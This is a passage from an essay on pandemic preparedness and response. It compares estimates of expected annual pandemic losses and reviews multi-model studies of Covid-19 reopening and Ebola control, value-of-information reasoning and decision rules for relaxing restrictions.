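| Which measures to use in an established epidemic | Growth, severity by age and hospital capacity | Several transmission models |
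| When to relax | All of this, and how earlier measures worked | Models that planners update with new data |

### How much to spend before an outbreak

Vaccine factories, surveillance and stockpiles are worth more when pandemics are more frequent or more harmful. Economists combine frequency and harm in an expected annual loss, the average harm per year over all possible pandemics.

*Pandemic risk* (Fan, Jamison and Summers, 2017) estimates the average yearly loss from pandemic influenza. Fan, Jamison and Summers fitted a fat-tailed curve to historical pandemics and to the output of a model built for insurers, and got an average of 720,000 deaths a year. They valued those deaths by how much people pay, or demand, for small changes in their own risk of dying. With lost income included, the total was about $500 billion a year, or 0.6 per cent of global income. Studies that count only economic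 losses get much smaller figures. The National Academies' *The Neglected Dimension of Global Security* (2016) put economic losses at over $60 billion a year. This was twice the World Bank's estimate because the National Academies' model included rarer and more extreme pandemics.

Glennerster, Snyder and Tan (2023), in *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics*, covered epidemics of all kinds and added the cost of lost schooling. They took the distribution of intensity from Marani and colleagues' corrected curve, based how often epidemics start on the last 20 years of data, and valued each death at $1.3 million. They estimated a loss of $712 billion a year, 73 per cent of it from deaths. Their earlier estimate, in *The Value of Pandemic Preparedness* (2022), was $800 billion.

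The totals of $500 billion and $712 billion rest on very different death tolls, although they look similar. By my calculation, Glennerster and colleagues implicitly expect about 240,000 deaths a year. That is a third of what Fan and colleagues expect from influenza alone, but Glennerster and colleagues value each death nearly four times as highly, partly because they allow for rising incomes. Madhav and colleagues simulated 2.5 million deaths a year, about ten times as many as Glennerster and colleagues expect. At $1.3 million each, those deaths alone would cost more than $3 trillion a year.

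Rare events dominate all of these estimates. Madhav and colleagues simulated 100,000 versions of the coming year, and the 1.4 per cent of simulated epidemics that killed more than 50 million people caused 68 per cent of all the deaths. Marani and colleagues' curve has no finite mean, so Glennerster and colleagues had to cap intensity, and they chose the highest estimate for the 1918 influenza, 17.8 deaths per thousand people per year. Without that cap the annual loss rises to $1,486 billion, so more than half of the uncapped total comes from deaths above the cap. Halving the cap lowers the annual loss to $494 billion.

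Nobody knows which total is right, but the decision to invest may not depend on it. Glennerster and colleagues evaluated a programme that would spend $60 billion upfront on vaccine factories and supplies, then $5 billion a year. The world could then vaccinate 70 per cent of its people within six months, whereas producing enough Covid-19 vaccine for that share took about two years. They estimate a net gain of more than $500 billion compared with investing only once a pandemic has begun. At their 4 per cent discount rate, the programme would cost about $185 billion even if the annual payments never ended. Its benefits are proportional to expected losses, so it would roughly break even if those losses were 30 per cent of their main estimate. None of the scenarios they tested cut losses by more than half.

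Private companies have little reason to build this capacity themselves. Covid-19 vaccines sold for $6 to $40, while each course of annual production capacity in early 2021 was worth an estimated $5,800 to society.

The case for vaccine factories also depends on the assumption that vaccinating 70 per cent of people ends the epidemic. The case for stockpiling a finished vaccine depends even more on assumptions about transmission. *Quantifying the impact of a broadly protective sarbecovirus vaccine* models a stockpiled vaccine against future relatives of the SARS virus and finds that its value varies widely between scenarios. The vaccine would also be useless against influenza.

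The same applies to preventing viruses from passing from animals to people, for which Vora and colleagues proposed spending $20 billion a year. At $1.3 million per death, the spending would have to prevent about 15,000 deaths a year to justify its cost, which is 6 per cent of the lowest death estimate above and 0.6 per cent of the highest. *Natural Spillover Risk and Disease Outbreaks* disputes the mortality figure behind the proposal, but the spending could be justified even if the figure were much lower. It is harder to establish whether the money would prevent even 15,000 deaths, and whether it would save more lives if governments spent it on tuberculosis.

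### Acting in the first weeks

In the first weeks, the risk of an extreme outcome justifies measures that are cheap enough to use in many false alarms. Their effects should also be easy to reverse. A government can end traveller quarantine in a day with little lasting harm. It can reopen schools just as quickly, but pupils will still have missed lessons. Glennerster and colleagues use a World Bank estimate that school disruption in the Covid-19 pandemic will cost pupils $10 trillion in lifetime earnings, almost three quarters of the value of the output lost in the pandemic.

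Plans can badly underestimate such costs. *A Multi-Criteria Framework for Pandemic Response Measures* (Ekenberg, Mihai and colleagues, 2021) describes Romania's 2016 assessment of a severe influenza epidemic. The assessment assumed that school closures would affect at most 500,000 pupils for more than a week, and that the economic cost would be no more than €500 million. Between March and July 2020, 900,000 pupils went without education for four months, and the measures cost over €4 billion.

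A trigger is a rule, agreed before an outbreak, that ties a measure to something officials can observe. For example, a government might decide to impose a 30-day policy of quarantining all arrivals once a second country reports sustained transmission, and to renew the policy only if estimates of the fatality rate stay above a set level. Such a rule saves time at the start, when infections can multiply sevenfold in two weeks. Because the policy expires, someone also has to justify continuing it.

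In *Infectious disease pandemic planning and response* (9 January 2020), Shearer, Moss and colleagues found that most pandemic plans acknowledged the importance of early data but did not say how the data would change decisions. They propose a decision model that officials update as results come in from studies of the first few hundred cases. Investigators in these studies follow confirmed cases and the people they live with, recording when symptoms begin and how each illness ends, which avoids much of the bias in routine reporting. Once the estimates are good enough, the government switches from general measures to targeted ones.

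The best targeted measure depends on how severe the virus is and how easily it spreads. In influenza simulations that Shearer and colleagues cite, giving out antiviral drugs liberally could stop a severe virus that spreads slowly, because doctors see most cases. Against a mild virus that spreads quickly, the same drugs would help patients but hardly slow the epidemic. Triggers should therefore use measured severity and transmissibility. Britain was among the countries whose plans in 2009 were made for a bird flu much deadlier than the virus that arrived.

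### Choosing between measures in an established epidemic

Planners need a transmission model to compare closures, vaccines and protection for particular age groups, but different models often give very different numbers. In *Multiple models for outbreak decision support in the face of uncertainty*, Shea, Borchering and colleagues (2023) tested how much these differences affect a decision.

Sixteen research groups, using 17 models, projected six months of Covid-19 in a typical American county of 100,000 people. The county had closed its schools and non-essential workplaces, and by 15 May 2020 it had recorded 180 cases and six deaths. The groups compared four rules for reopening workplaces while schools stayed closed. Each group supplied a full probability distribution for every outcome. The organisers combined these with equal weight, showed all the groups the results without names, held a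 discussion and asked for a second round of projections.

| Rule for reopening workplaces | Reduction in infections | Median days closed |
|---|---|---|
| Stay closed for six months | 82% | 184 |
| Reopen when daily cases fall below 5% of their peak | 66% | 129 |
| Reopen two weeks after the peak | 46% | 96 |
| Reopen at once | None | 0 |

The models mostly ranked the policies in the same order but gave widely different numbers of infections. Most individual models expressed less than half of the uncertainty in the combined projection. The combined projection showed risks that a median estimate would have hidden. Staying closed and reopening two weeks after the peak gave similar median peaks in hospital admissions, but a county with 200 beds had an 11 per cent chance of running out under the first policy and a 34 per cent chance under the second.

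Shea and colleagues later compared the projections with 84 counties of similar size that had kept restrictions in place. The median county recorded 48 deaths, while the combined projection had a median of 73 and a much wider range.

The models' agreement on the order of the four rules is weaker evidence than it seems. The rules differ mainly in how long workplaces stay closed, so almost any model in which contact spreads the virus will rank the longest closure as best for health. Ranking the rules by fewest days closed gives exactly the reverse order. To choose between them, a county has to know how much each extra day of closure improves health, and the models disagreed on that. By the combined medians, waiting for the 5 per cent threshold instead of reopening two weeks after the peak adds 33 days of closure and prevents about 290 infections per extra day. The next 55 days prevent about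 140 infections per day. The study left out the economic cost of those days.

The study was also too slow for the decision it examined. The groups received the question at the end of May and finished in mid-July, two months after the reopening date. The Scenario Modeling Hub, which grew partly out of this work, later produced repeat projections for the Omicron variant in just over two weeks.

A study of Ebola is a better test because it compared different kinds of measure. Li, Bjørnstad and colleagues (2017), in *Essential information*, recoded 37 published models of the 2014 epidemic and ran them all in a population of 10,000 with ten initial infections. Without any measures, the projections ranged from 184 to 9,887 cases. They then tested five measures, each of which changed the rate it targets by 30 per cent. Reducing transmission at funerals ranked first in 22 models and in the top two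 in 29. Reducing transmission in the community ranked first in ten models and in the top two in 33. Increasing the share of patients in hospital never ranked first.

Most of the 22 models that favoured reducing funeral transmission do not represent funerals, which weakens this agreement. *Concurrent assessment of epidemiological and operational uncertainties for optimal outbreak control* (Li, Ferrari and colleagues, 2019) counts 17 models with neither a hospital nor a funeral group, and reducing funeral transmission ranked best in all of them. The researchers had to estimate its effect in these models from the more detailed ones. The agreement is also weaker because six of the eight models that did include both hospitals and funerals favoured reducing community transmission.

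The ranking also depends on the assumption that all the measures are equally strong. If a government could cut community transmission by 50 per cent instead of 30, while the other measures stayed at 30, cutting community transmission would be the best choice in 32 models. Planners therefore need separate estimates of what each measure can achieve in practice, because an epidemic model takes these as inputs.

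### What information is worth

These results raise the question of which uncertainties are worth resolving. Decision analysts measure this by the value of information, the amount by which new knowledge would lower the expected loss. If L(a, θ) is the loss from policy a when scenario θ is true, the value of learning the scenario exactly is

min over a of E[L(a, θ)] − E[min over a of L(a, θ)]

The left-hand term is the expected loss when planners must choose now, and the right-hand term is the expected loss when they can choose after learning the truth.

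In the earlier invented example, light measures lose 5, 100 and 1,000 in the mild, serious and extreme scenarios, and strong measures lose 60, 80 and 300. The probabilities are 72, 25 and 3 per cent. A planner who must choose now picks light measures and expects to lose 58.6. A planner who knew the scenario would use light measures only in the mild one and would expect to lose 0.72 × 5 + 0.25 × 80 + 0.03 × 300 = 32.6. The value of perfect information is the difference, 58.6 − 32.6 = 26.

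A study that only showed whether the epidemic was mild would be worth the full 26, because strong measures are best in both other scenarios. Once planners know it isn't mild, a further study that distinguished serious from extreme would be worth nothing for this choice, even though losses differ enormously between the two. That study could still help with other decisions, such as how many hospital beds to prepare.

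Li and colleagues (2017) found the same pattern in the Ebola models. Knowing which model was right would have cut expected cases by 11 per cent, or about 3,300 cases in the real epidemic. Learning the right model structure would have achieved 82 per cent of that gain. Learning whether the caseload would be high or low would have achieved only 12 per cent, although public debate at the time was mostly about caseloads. When Li and colleagues (2019) also allowed for uncertainty about the cost and effectiveness of measures, the potential gain rose to more than 50 per cent. Learning how the disease spread was most valuable with a large budget, but learning how well the measures worked was equally valuable with a small one.

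Planners can act while they gather information. Suppose the government imposes strong measures at once, runs a study that shows within weeks whether the epidemic is mild, and lifts the measures if it is. If the early measures add 4 to the loss in the mild scenario, the expected loss is about 35, compared with 58.6 for light measures throughout and 72.2 for strong measures throughout. The expected shortfall over the worst 10 per cent of outcomes is 146, the same as for strong measures throughout. A planner who minimises expected loss and one who focuses on the tail would both choose this policy.

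The advantage depends on the government lifting strong measures, as promised, when the study shows the epidemic is mild. The policy still beats light measures on average as long as the government does this on time in at least 37 per cent of mild cases.

### Relaxing measures

A planner who focuses on tail risk may keep restrictions for too long, because unlikely disasters still influence the choice of policy after evidence has made them less likely. The table continues the example, assuming two studies. Each study's result is five times as likely in the mild scenario as in the serious one, and ten times as likely in the mild scenario as in the extreme one. The probability of the mild scenario is 93 per cent after one study and almost 99 per cent after two. Each cell gives the preferred policy, with the figures for light and then strong measures.

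| Rule | Before the studies | After one study | After two studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Light (59, 72) | Light (15, 62) | Light (7, 60) |
| Ambiguity aversion | Strong (113, 74) | Light (24, 63) | Light (8, 60) |
| Expected shortfall, worst 10% | Strong (370, 146) | Strong (105, 82) | Light (22, 64) |
| Maximin | Strong (1,000, 300) | Strong (1,000, 300) | Strong (1,000, 300) |

Most cautious planners can relax as they update on new evidence, though those who use expected shortfall need more evidence than those who are averse to ambiguity. A planner who uses maximin does not relax until the extreme scenario is ruled out completely. The cautious planner in Barnett and colleagues' model ended quarantine much later than the neutral one, but that planner could not update.

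Shea, Tildesley and colleagues (2014), in *Adaptive Management and the Value of Information*, recommend building learning into outbreak policy from the start. Atkins, Jewell and colleagues (2020), in *Anticipating future learning affects current control decisions*, distinguish passive planners, who update their beliefs as data arrive, from active planners, who also choose measures partly for what they will reveal. An active planner might, for example, reopen schools in some regions before others to see what happens.

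Rules for relaxing restrictions also have to be precise enough to follow. All the groups that worked with Shea and colleagues struggled to interpret the official American guidance on reopening. In the first round, one rule allowed reopening when cases fell to 1 per cent of their peak. In several models cases never fell that far, so the rule amounted to staying closed. The organisers changed the threshold to 5 per cent and specified that officials should compare a seven-day average of reported cases with its highest value so far.

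The area a rule covers also matters. *Local lockdowns outperform global lockdown*, a study of Ontario, finds that thinly populated counties can reopen before the rest, but that the advantage disappears if each county sets its own triggers instead of the province coordinating them.

### Who should lead, and who should decide

The case for putting tail methods first, as Cirillo and Taleb do, is strongest before an outbreak and in its first weeks, when a model's inputs are mostly guesses. Marion and colleagues put models first, and their case is strongest once governments must choose between measures. Using several models answers some of the objections to modelling because it shows where the models disagree. It does not help if they all leave out the same thing, as many projections did with new variants.

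Nascimento de Lima and colleagues take a middle position. They use models within a robust decision rule, but must choose the scenarios and the degree of caution. The three camps differ mainly on how soon model results become good enough to use. That timing depends on the pathogen and the quality of surveillance.

Each method also uses numbers that depend on an attitude to risk. Glennerster and colleagues estimate an annual loss of $712 billion if they discount the future at 4 per cent a year, and $2.1 trillion at 2 per cent. The share of worst outcomes averaged in an expected shortfall and the value placed on a life are similar choices. Epidemiologists can explain what follows from each choice, but they have no special authority to decide how much risk a population should bear.

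Birch would normally leave that choice to ministers, and Shearer and colleagues likewise want their decision model to present options rather than a single best strategy. Ministers can't be expected to choose a coefficient of ambiguity aversion, but they can make concrete choices. In the county that Shea and colleagues studied, for example, they could decide whether to keep workplaces closed for another 88 days to cut the risk of running out of hospital beds from 34 to 11 per cent.

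Ekenberg and colleagues would involve many more people, including hospital staff, employers, patients waiting for other treatment and women at risk of domestic violence. Each group would state its priorities, and analysts would combine them with the output of an epidemic model. The researchers argue that this would make measures more acceptable and spread responsibility for the result, making unpopular decisions less politically damaging. But spreading responsibility would also keep voters from knowing whom to blame. Governments can avoid this by consulting widely and leaving the final decision to one accountable minister.

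There is too little time for consultation in the first weeks of an outbreak, so Ekenberg and colleagues want most of the process in place before an emergency. Elected officials could decide in advance how much risk justifies each measure and set the triggers accordingly. When an outbreak begins, advisers would only have to report whether the evidence has met a trigger, and ministers would have to explain publicly any decision not to follow it.
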